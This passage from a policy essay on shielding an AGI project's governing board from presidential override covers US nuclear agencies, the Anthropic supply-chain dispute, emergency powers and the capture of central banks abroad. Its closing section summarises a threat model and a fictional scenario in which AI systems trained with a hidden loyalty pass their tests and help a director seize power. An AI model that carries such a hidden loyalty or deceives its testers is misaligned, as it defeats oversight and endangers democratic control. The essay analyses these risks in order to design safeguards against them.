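Congress could reduce this risk by giving board members access to classified information by virtue of their office, as members of Congress and federal judges already have. It could also make an approval invalid unless every sitting member had seen the same evidence, so that locking a member out would stop the project. Four other members could still suspend a colleague they suspected of spying. Congress set a useful precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which defined a class of nuclear secrets and put a civilian commission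 in charge of them. A president would probably argue that *Egan* forbids such limits, and no court has settled how far Congress can go.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

That civilian commission, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), is probably the closest the United States has come to the example board. Its five members ran the nuclear weapons programme and had the same removal protection as FTC commissioners.

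After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. The AEC's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met in late October. All eight who attended opposed a crash programme, partly because they thought such a weapon could become a means of genocide and partly because nobody had a design that was sure to work. The commissioners split three to two against it.

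President Truman then met with the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, and the Secretaries of State and Defense for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, decided to go ahead.

Congress had left the decision to Truman, so he did not have to break or suspend any law. The 1946 Act allowed the AEC to make weapons only at the President's express direction. Truman published a short statement citing his duty as commander-in-chief to see that the country could defend itself. The advisers' report stayed secret for more than twenty years. The commissioners could object only in private, and the leaders of the congressional committee that oversaw them mostly wanted the bomb.

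The first full test, in November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device nine months later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Truman may therefore have been right to go ahead, but he was not short of time. Physicists found a workable design only in 1951, and the test came 33 months after his decision. Publishing an edited version of the scientists' argument first would have done very little harm.

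A board that controls clearances can evidently misuse them too. In June 1954 the AEC, by then under a chairman who had supported the hydrogen bomb, voted four to one to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The original charges included his opposition to the bomb, though the commissioners based their final decision on his character and associations. The Secretary of Energy voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

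### Going around the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's job of licensing civilian reactors. The NRC has five seats, a limit on how many members can belong to one party, and the same removal clause as the AEC. Many people in both parties thought it was too slow, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to speed it up.

President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, reconsider its model of the harm from low doses of radiation, and reorganise its staff in consultation with DOGE. His published reasons included national security and the electricity AI would need. Executive Order 14215 had already imposed White House review on the NRC.

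Three weeks later the President dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, in an email that gave no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. Hanson called the dismissal unlawful but does not appear to have sued.

The President also moved some decisions to other departments. In companion orders, he told the Energy Department to approve experimental reactors, with a goal of three running by 4 July 2026. He told the Army to have one operating at a domestic base by September 2028. The Atomic Energy Act already exempts many reactors built for those departments from NRC licensing, and Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to create a faster approval route for designs that either department had tested. People who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing before the NRC licenses it, but they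 have no equivalent right when the Energy Department approves one.

The orders remain in force, and since *Slaughter* a dismissed commissioner would have little chance in court. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, recalls that the federal electricity regulator resisted the President's efforts to favour coal in his first term, but she strongly doubts that it would do so again (quoted in Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

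The example board would be just as easy to avoid if its statute covered only one named project. A president could start a second project in the Defense Department, or have an intelligence agency train the next model. The law should therefore bar every federal body from conducting a large training run without the board's approval.

### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic involved a private company, but the documents give an unusually clear record of how officials used a security power and how judges responded. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the history. Anthropic's contracts barred the Defense Department from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department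 demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The next day the NRC, still formally an independent commission, refused a request to use Claude.

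The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes. Under the first, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which ones the department considered. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Judge Rita Lin found that the department had mostly gone through the motions:

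- The whole published rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.
- Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any.
- He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, again without discussing alternatives.
- On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

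The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company gave evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the statute, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage. She had already blocked the designation for more than five months while the case was under way.

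Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

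The judges disagreed about whether the 2018 statute requires bad intent. The statute covers acts that "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic's actions mattered and its motives did not, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was worried about deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a list that starts with "sabotage." Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still pending in November. Lin's ruling remained in effect in late September, so one designation was unlawful while the parallel one was valid.

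At the hearing in May, two judges treated AI's unpredictability as a reason to accept the government's distrust. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them called Claude "a fundamental black box". A court could say the same of any advanced model, including one the example board had approved.

A federal board would also be in a weaker position than Anthropic. Lin relied heavily on the company's rights to free speech and due process, which a government body does not normally have against the government. The board's statute would need to give it an explicit right to challenge an override.

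### The order to suspend two models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These controls can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company withdrew the models from everyone because it had no way to check its users' nationality.

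The letter did not explain the security concern, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Officials had reason to worry about models that are good at finding such flaws, but outsiders could not tell who was right. Wilf-Townsend writes that the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and Anthropic's self-interested rebuttal.

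Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a lawsuit would have been difficult. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The company had said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

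An order of this kind could immediately bar foreign researchers from a state AGI project. The president could also offer to lift the order if the project gave the White House access that the board had refused.

### What emergency powers could reach

If the project's computers belong to a federal department, a president may not need emergency powers to redirect them. Those powers matter more when the project rents computers, buys chips or employs staff through private firms. The table lists some emergency powers a president might use.

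| Power | Possible use against the project | Existing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put military orders ahead of the project's at a chip maker or data centre | Congress has to renew most of it every few years |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with a foreign supplier or partner | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Communications Act, wartime powers | Close or take over network connections | The President must proclaim a war or threat of war |
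| Reserve call-up | Send engineers who are military reservists to active duty | Up to 24 months at a time |
| Security dismissals in the civil service | Suspend a tester without pay, then dismiss the tester | Many permanent staff get charges and a hearing, but inside their own agency |

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic. The Act lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them first. It also lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defence. President Biden used another part of it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

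The President gains several other powers by declaring a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration lasts a year, and the President can renew it indefinitely. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto it, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

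Courts do not always defer to the executive when it claims emergency powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Judges seem more willing to decide what a statute allows than whether a threat is real, so a drafter should state exactly what an emergency permits rather than rely on a court to find that no emergency exists.

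### When a president should be able to overrule the board

The best argument for an override is speed. If a foreign state were using AI to attack hospitals or the power grid, seven board members might take too long to approve a model that could help stop it. A president may also have intelligence that would endanger its source if shared, even with the board. And in a war the armed forces need one commander, whom voters can hold responsible if the country loses. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which favours strict limits on government AI, accepts that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition.

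These arguments justify a narrow override, mainly for using an existing model for a few days. They seldom justify starting a training run that takes months, because there would be time to ask the board or Congress. They do not justify moving the weights out of the board's custody, because nobody could reverse that after the emergency. It should be easier to order work to stop than to order it to go ahead.

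**Time limits** help most if the override ends automatically. Congress could require an override to end after fourteen days unless both chambers passed a law to extend it. The President could not then prolong the override with a veto, whereas under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 a president can keep an emergency in force by vetoing Congress's resolution to end it. A president might declare a second emergency on day fifteen, so the law should also forbid a new override on the same facts.

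**Written findings and notice to Congress** need not cause much delay. Under the covert-action rules, which Congress tightened after the Iran-Contra affair, a president who must act immediately has 48 hours to put the decision in writing. In exceptional cases, the president may notify only eight congressional leaders. The example board's statute could copy both rules and require the finding to name the threat, the alternatives and the exact use of the model. The Anthropic designation suggests that officials may fill in such forms with standard phrases. Even so, the missing explanations gave Lin a specific defect to rule on. The statute should make any override without these explanations invalid from the start, and require someone other than the party seeking the model to write the assessment.

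**A second signature** could come from the Attorney General or another official confirmed by the Senate. After *Slaughter*, the President could dismiss an official who refused to sign, but would have to do it openly. In 1973 President Nixon lost his Attorney General and deputy attorney general in one evening before he found someone willing to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the public reaction helped bring Nixon down. A second signature is the weakest of the limits because a loyal official would sign anything.

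Cleared judges can examine secret evidence. Eleven federal judges already sit on a special court that hears applications for surveillance of suspected foreign agents. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. The same timetable would suit an override of the board. But the surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. The board's own lawyer should therefore see the evidence and argue against the override. Judges might still refuse to settle a dispute between a president and a federal board, especially during a war.

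All four limits fail if nobody outside the president's circle knows about an override. Forethought suggests comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to a court or congressional committee about suspicious behaviour, and a right for whistleblowers in security agencies to speak to Congress. The AGI project's computers could send a sealed record of every large run and every new internal use directly to the surveillance court. A president who wanted to hide a run or use would then also need technicians to tamper with the record.

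## Learning from boards and central banks captured abroad

American presidents have pressured protected bodies for decades, but until recently few tried to take one over completely. Leaders in several other countries have tried, sometimes over many years. Central banks provide the best evidence on how well legal protection holds, because nearly every country has one, their laws are similar enough to compare, and inflation gives a rough measure of the results.

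### Scoring independence in law and in practice

The usual measure of legal independence comes from Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), who read the central bank laws of 72 countries. They scored sixteen features of each law from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into an index:

I = 0.20G + 0.15P + 0.15O + 0.50L

G is the score for the governor's position, P for who makes monetary policy, O for the bank's legal objectives, and L for limits on lending to the government. G is the average of four scores: how long the governor's term is, who appoints the governor, who can dismiss them and on what grounds, and whether they may hold another office. The dismissal rule therefore makes up only 5 per cent of the index, so a bank whose governor the president could dismiss at will might still score 0.95.

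Two researchers have since extended this work. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and groups the legal provisions in much the same way. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023, and the index also includes the bank's finances and reporting duties. Legal independence is still rising on Romelli's measure. A literature survey by Eijffinger and de Haan, summarised in IMFS (2026), counts 35 reforms since 2016 that increased independence and seven that reduced it.

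Measures of actual independence are cruder. The oldest is how often a country changes its central bank governor. If governors usually serve at least four or five years, turnover is no more than 0.2 to 0.25 a year, and a much higher figure suggests that governments are dismissing them. Argentina changed its governor nearly once a year between 1950 and 1989. But turnover can also be low because a compliant governor has given the government no reason to dismiss them.

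Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used a more direct measure. She read regular country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and recorded each time a report described political pressure and whether the bank seemed to resist or give in. About 10 per cent of the banks faced pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. In a later chapter, *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), she reports that about 39 per cent had faced it at least once since 2010.

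### What the statistics show

Early results on central bank independence were encouraging. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had clearly lower inflation, with no loss of growth. Cukierman and his co-authors found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where governor turnover was the better predictor. In *Central Bank Independence in the World*, Garriga (2016) assembled data on 182 countries and found that the link between legal independence and inflation depended heavily on which countries she included.

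In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson (2008) sorted countries by how tightly other institutions, such as courts and legislatures, constrained the executive, and compared inflation before and after central bank reforms. Inflation fell most in countries with moderate constraints. Their explanation was that governments under strong constraints already had fairly good policies, so reform had little to improve, while leaders under weak constraints could ignore the new law. Zimbabwe strengthened its central bank's legal independence in 1995, and by mid-2008 its official annual inflation rate exceeded 200 million per cent.

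Binder's results also suggest that legal protection has limits. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, a summary for Econbrowser, she reports that banks with strong legal protection faced pressure no less often overall, though they faced it slightly less often in lower-income countries. Higher inflation was associated with political pressure but not with weak legal protection.

The type of government also seems to matter. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Gavin and Manger, 2023) found that populist governments were far more likely to attack their central banks publicly, and that interest rates tended to fall and inflation to rise when they did. Public pressure from other governments had no such effect. The paper explains the difference with a model in which a government that does not mind the damage from a public fight can often get concessions without changing the law.

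Lambert, Kokas and Michaelides (2025) identified political appointments as another way round the law. Using governors' biographies, press coverage and expert opinions, they found that appointments had become more political since the 1980s, especially after reforms meant to insulate central banks. A likely reason is that choosing the governor matters much more to a minister who can no longer legally give the governor orders. Political appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results.

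None of these studies can show that independence, or the lack of it, caused the results. A public that hates inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation. High inflation can also lead a government to blame and replace the governor. Many countries reformed their central banks in the 1990s, when inflation was falling almost everywhere. Politically motivated replacements of governors are also concentrated in a few countries, so a small number of cases can shape the averages.

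Binder's measure also misses private pressure of the kind President Nixon applied, because country reports don't record it. A completely captured bank might even appear to be under no pressure, since a leader doesn't need to press a governor who already agrees. Still, the statistics make it hard to believe that a good statute is enough. A single case shows how a leader gets around one.

### How Turkey's president took control of interest rates

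Turkey made its central bank independent in 2001, after a banking crisis. Inflation was close to 70 per cent that year and fell below 10 per cent within three years.

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has long believed that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what nearly all economists think. In May 2018, a few weeks before an election, he told Bloomberg Television that he planned to take more control of monetary policy. He won, and gained the much wider presidential powers that voters had narrowly approved in 2017. In July 2018 he used decrees to take the power to appoint the central bank governor from the cabinet and to cut the governor's term from five years to four.

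These changes would barely lower Turkey's score on Cukierman's index of central bank independence. Even if the new rules also let the President dismiss the governor at will, where the old law had allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, the three changes together would lower the score by less than 0.07 out of 1.

The table shows what happened to the governors.

| Governor | In office | Main interest rate | How the governor left |
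|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to July 2019 | 24% at the end | Dismissed after refusing to cut rates |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | Cut to 8.25%, then raised to 10.25% | Dismissed after the currency fell sharply |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | Raised to 19% | Dismissed two days after the last increase |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to June 2023 | Cut to 8.5% | Replaced after the 2023 election |
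| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 to February 2024 | Raised to 45% | Resigned |
| Fatih Karahan | From February 2024 | Raised to 50%, later cut | |

Erdoğan openly said he dismissed Çetinkaya because the governor had been told several times to cut rates and had not done it. Over the next two years he also dismissed deputy governors and members of the rate-setting committee, and the bank removed its chief economist. In January 2022 he replaced the head of the statistics agency, weeks after it reported inflation of 36 per cent. Turkey changed its central bank governor five times in less than five years, or about 1.1 times a year.

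Inflation was already about 19 per cent when Kavcıoğlu began cutting rates in September 2021. The lira lost more than 40 per cent of its value against the dollar that year, which made imports much more expensive, and official inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022. Energy prices had risen everywhere after Russia invaded Ukraine, but euro-area inflation peaked in the same month at 10.6 per cent. Most of the gap is probably due to Turkish policy.

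After his re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed a more conventional finance minister and let the bank raise rates. Inflation still climbed to about 75 per cent in May 2024 before falling to about 31 per cent at the end of 2025. The reversal restored conventional policy but not independence, because it depended on the same president changing his mind. The bank also needed a rate of 50 per cent in 2024, whereas 24 per cent had been enough to bring inflation down in 2019.

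Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled too late to help Çetinkaya, who had already been out of office for nearly five years. In June 2024 it annulled the 2018 provision that let the President end a governor's term early, holding that such a rule required an ordinary law.

A president who can keep replacing people until one agrees could capture an AGI project's board the same way, without any member accepting a bribe or breaking a rule. Uysal and Kavcıoğlu, for example, may have sincerely believed in lower rates.

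### Mexico's removal by constitutional amendment

Erdoğan kept Turkey's central bank but replaced its leaders. Mexico's government abolished its regulators, even though the constitution protected several of them.

A 2013 reform gave constitutional autonomy to Mexico's competition and telecommunications regulators. In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish them along with five other bodies, including the two energy regulators and the institute that enforced the public's right to government information. He argued that they cost too much, duplicated the work of ministries and served private companies. In June his coalition won just over half of the votes for the lower house and nearly three quarters of its seats. Congress and a majority of state legislatures approved the amendment by December, under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum.

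New commissions for competition and telecommunications have taken over the work of the old ones. The President proposes their members and the Senate confirms them, but the commissions belong to the executive branch. A ministry now handles most information requests that the old institute would have decided. The central bank kept its autonomy, perhaps because investors would have reacted at once.

López Obrador had already weakened several of these bodies by other means. The information institute needed five commissioners to decide appeals, but from April 2023 it had only four because the Senate had not filled the empty seats. It could not rule on appeals for months, until the Supreme Court let it work with four. Supporters of abolition could then point out that the institute was not doing its job.

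No removal clause can protect a board from a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution. In the United States such a majority is very unlikely, since an amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. But the example board would be created by an ordinary statute, so a president with a friendly Congress could abolish it without amending the Constitution.

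### When voters change the government but not the boards

Experience in Turkey and Mexico suggests that protection from removal should be stronger. Hungary and Poland show the risk of strengthening it. In both countries, a governing party filled protected posts with its own people, who stayed in them after the party lost an election.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, with a two-thirds majority for most of that time. Gizińska (2026) explains in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* that the long terms Fidesz gave the heads of courts and oversight bodies were formally meant to ensure stability but also kept its appointees in office. Constitutional Court judges served twelve years, or three parliamentary terms. The constitution also required a two-thirds majority for laws in about 35 areas, including taxes and family policy.

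The Budget Council, on which Fidesz appointees sat, could have brought down a new government by vetoing the national budget. If parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it, and President Tamás Sulyok was widely seen as an Orbán ally. DW reported that Fidesz's majority also changed the constitution to strengthen the president's position while the party was trailing by about ten points in the polls.

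On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 54 per cent of the votes and 70 per cent of the seats. Fidesz had won about 68 per cent of the seats with the same share of votes in 2022, as Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*. The electoral system thus let Magyar rewrite the constitution, as it had Orbán. On 13 July parliament passed the 17th amendment by 139 votes to 6, with 54 members not taking part, according to Kiss and Konya (2026), in *Hungarian parliament removes President Tamás Sulyok from office*.

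One sentence in the amendment ended President Sulyok's term. A new age limit of 70 removed four of the fifteen Constitutional Court judges, including the court's president. The amendment also shortened terms on the court to nine years, abolished the Budget Council's veto and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. But it transferred some power to the court by letting it elect its own president and review tax and budget laws again. Sulyok criticised the amendment but said on 18 July that he would sign it (Shelton 2026, *Hungary's president signs amendment ending his own term*).

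The law professor Nóra Chronowski defends President Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argues that Sulyok had signed without comment earlier amendments that weakened basic rights, and objected only when his own job was at stake. She also notes that Fidesz ended officials' terms in the same way in 2012, when the president of the Supreme Court, András Baka, and the data protection commissioner lost their posts. European courts later ruled against Hungary in both cases, but neither man got his job back.

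Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the removals lacked due process. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) criticised the five-day public comment period, when Hungarian law requires at least eight days for an ordinary bill. Gizińska adds that any later government with a two-thirds majority could use the precedent.

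Three lawyers from the Helsinki Committee take a position between these two. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), they accept that Sulyok's removal could be justified but say the government hardly tried to justify it. They would have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement, and given today's opposition a real say in choosing the replacements. This seems the better approach, because it depends on how judges got their seats rather than on their age or how they vote. But it would also remove more people at once, which might make it attractive to a less scrupulous government.

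According to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, expects to adopt an opinion on 11 or 12 December 2026. That is nearly five months after Sulyok agreed to sign.

The government did not have to dismiss everyone. The prosecutor general resigned in July, citing political pressure (Özen 2026, *Magyar'dan ilk adım*), and parliament chose Péter Fejes to replace him in November (Euronews 2026, *Hungary appoints new prosecutor for anti-graft drive after Orbán fall*). Mihály Varga, the central bank governor and Orbán's former finance minister, was still in office that month. One economist thinks Magyar kept him to avoid unsettling the markets (László 2026, *Róna Péter tudja, miért tartja posztján Varga Mihályt Magyar Péter*). EU law also limits the grounds for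 dismissing a national central bank governor and lets the governor appeal to the EU's highest court.

The central bank also shows how insulation could hide misconduct. Varga's predecessor, György Matolcsy, had been Orbán's economy minister before he ran the bank for twelve years. In October 2026 investigators detained him over foundations set up by the bank that managed more than €1 billion of public money. He denies wrongdoing (Euronews 2026, *Former Hungarian central bank chief detained in fraud probe*). Critics also accuse Varga, who was finance minister at the time, of ignoring Matolcsy's dealings (Farkas 2026, *Egyre többen firtatják Varga Mihály személyi felelősségét a Matolcsy-korszakban eltűnt százmilliárdokért*). The allegations remain unproven, but similar misconduct would be easy to hide on a board that nobody outside can inspect.

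Poland's Law and Justice party lost the October 2023 election, but its ally Andrzej Duda remained president until August 2025, when another ally, Karol Nawrocki, succeeded him. The new government had a majority in parliament but not the three fifths it needed to override a presidential veto. Law and Justice appointees also controlled the Constitutional Tribunal. Adam Glapiński, the central bank governor, had cut interest rates by 0.75 percentage points five weeks before the election, with inflation at about 10 per cent. His second term runs to 2028. In 2024, government members of parliament began a process to put him on trial, but the tribunal had already ruled that this also required a three-fifths majority.

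The government could not change the law, so it relied on disputed readings of it. In December 2023 it used its powers as a company owner to replace the managers of public television, although Law and Justice had given the power to replace them to a special council. Weeks later it declared that the national prosecutor had never validly held his post, similar to the US Commerce Department's later claim that its contract with Natcast had never existed. Public television badly needed reform, and its news had been openly partisan for years. But the government's methods were hard to distinguish from those of one that simply wanted control.

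The previous Polish parliament had helped to start the trouble. Just before the 2015 election, which it was likely to lose, the Civic Platform party filled five seats on the tribunal, including two that would not become vacant until after the new parliament had met. Law and Justice used this as a reason to reject all five judges, although the tribunal found that three had been validly elected.

Long terms slow a president who wants to repair a board as much as one who wants to capture it. A better safeguard is to require each appointment to have support from more than one party, so that a new government inherits fewer members it has reason to distrust. The law should also forbid filling a seat before it is empty, or between an election and the day the winners take office.

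### Which warning signs came early enough

The table lists some signs that preceded these events and how much time each left for a response.

| Sign | Example | Time before the main damage |
|---|---|---|
| A leader claims the right to make the board's decisions | Erdoğan's interview in May 2018 | 14 months until the first dismissal |
| New rules on terms and appointments give one person more control | Turkey's decrees in July 2018 | 12 months |
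| Seats stay empty until the board cannot act | Mexico's information institute from April 2023 | 20 months until abolition |
| A minister moves straight to the head of the body | Matolcsy in 2013 | Visible on the day of appointment |
| A party that expects to lose strengthens its appointees | Hungary before the 2026 election | Several months |
| A dismissal follows an unwelcome decision | Ağbal in March 2021 | None |

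Public criticism of a board is the least useful sign of capture because it is so common. If a tenth of central banks come under pressure each year and few end up like Turkey's, people would soon ignore warnings issued after every hostile speech. Changes to the rules on appointment and removal are rarer and harder to explain away. They also happen on a specific date, so a statute could attach a consequence to them, such as a delay before they take effect.

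Appointing a minister as central bank governor is weak evidence of capture, since former ministers can make good governors. It is more worrying when the leader who made the appointment also controls the staff or the published figures. The harm in Turkey was already well under way when Erdoğan replaced the chief statistician.

Most of these signs were public, and people wrote about them at the time, but no one had both the power and a reason to respond. Erdoğan's allies had a majority in parliament when he issued the 2018 decrees, and so did López Obrador's when the information institute lost its quorum. Currency traders reacted faster than either parliament. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent on the first trading day after Ağbal's dismissal, but this did not save his policy. A secret AGI project has no currency for traders to sell, so its board would need some other outsider who could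 see the same signs and had the legal power to act on them.

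## Testing a design on an AGI project's governing board

Researchers have published several designs for governing an AGI project. The three considered here predate *Slaughter*, so they need checking against the new law as well as against a determined president.

### Three published designs

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes something close to the example board. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The project's staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. They would do this at several checkpoints:

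- before the main training run;
- after it, but before the further training that shapes how the model behaves;
- before the project's own staff put the model to work;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Only a supermajority of the board could let a model past a checkpoint. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run for a short time, and the President could order a halt alone, but the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. It would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two are hard to separate, since fear of a rival may affect how much risk members accept.

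The Energy Department must respond to the Safety Board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the NRC makes binding decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding too, and that power would probably make its members lose their removal protection after *Slaughter*. The supermajority rule is more likely to survive, and the Congressional Research Service lists such rules among the options Congress still has. The statute should fix the number of votes needed for approval, as on the example board, so that dismissing members cannot make approval easier.

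Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would have one or more companies develop AGI and let people around the world buy their shares. He says little about the board itself, except that it might meet more often than an ordinary company's board and have more resources for internal oversight. Control would depend mainly on the shares, which might carry one, ten or a thousand votes each, with the most powerful class going to founders and other key parties. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration, but under them a founder with 1 per cent of the shares, all in the thousand-vote class, would have 91 per cent of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares.

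Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out more detailed voting rules and takes the satellite organisation Intelsat as its model. Countries would vote in proportion to their investment. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founding members 15 per cent between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

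Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the project but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could pass the two-thirds test by itself. The second condition, that five other founders agree, may then be the one that matters. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, although two thirds of the votes would have to approve a general policy on when development may continue. The American representative would presumably take instructions from the President, who could therefore decide a great deal.

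### Why a central bank is a poor guide

A president who occupied the Federal Reserve's headquarters would still need banks and traders to treat orders issued from there as valid. Anyone who has an AI model's weights and the computers to run it can use the model, whether or not other people accept that person's authority. A court can restore a Federal Reserve governor's vote by declaring that she still holds her office, but a ruling that a copied model belongs to the board would not by itself stop someone from running it.

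Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a leader could also replace staff who might refuse an order with the project's own AI systems, made to obey only that leader. The leader could have systems trained with a secret loyalty, so that they pass their tests and serve the leader later. A few people might also claim exclusive access to the strongest models, citing security or productivity, and use them to plan, persuade or break into computer networks.

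The paper illustrates this with a fictional government project whose director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he orders the systems to build a secret loyalty to him into all their successors. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty because no other organisation has comparable models. The armed forces deploy the systems, and when the President escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

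The ending depends on armed forces that have automated much of their work. The earlier steps need much less, mainly a director who can secretly instruct the systems that build the next model. Human refusal mattered as recently as South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when commanders refused orders, an example Forethought cites in a later article.

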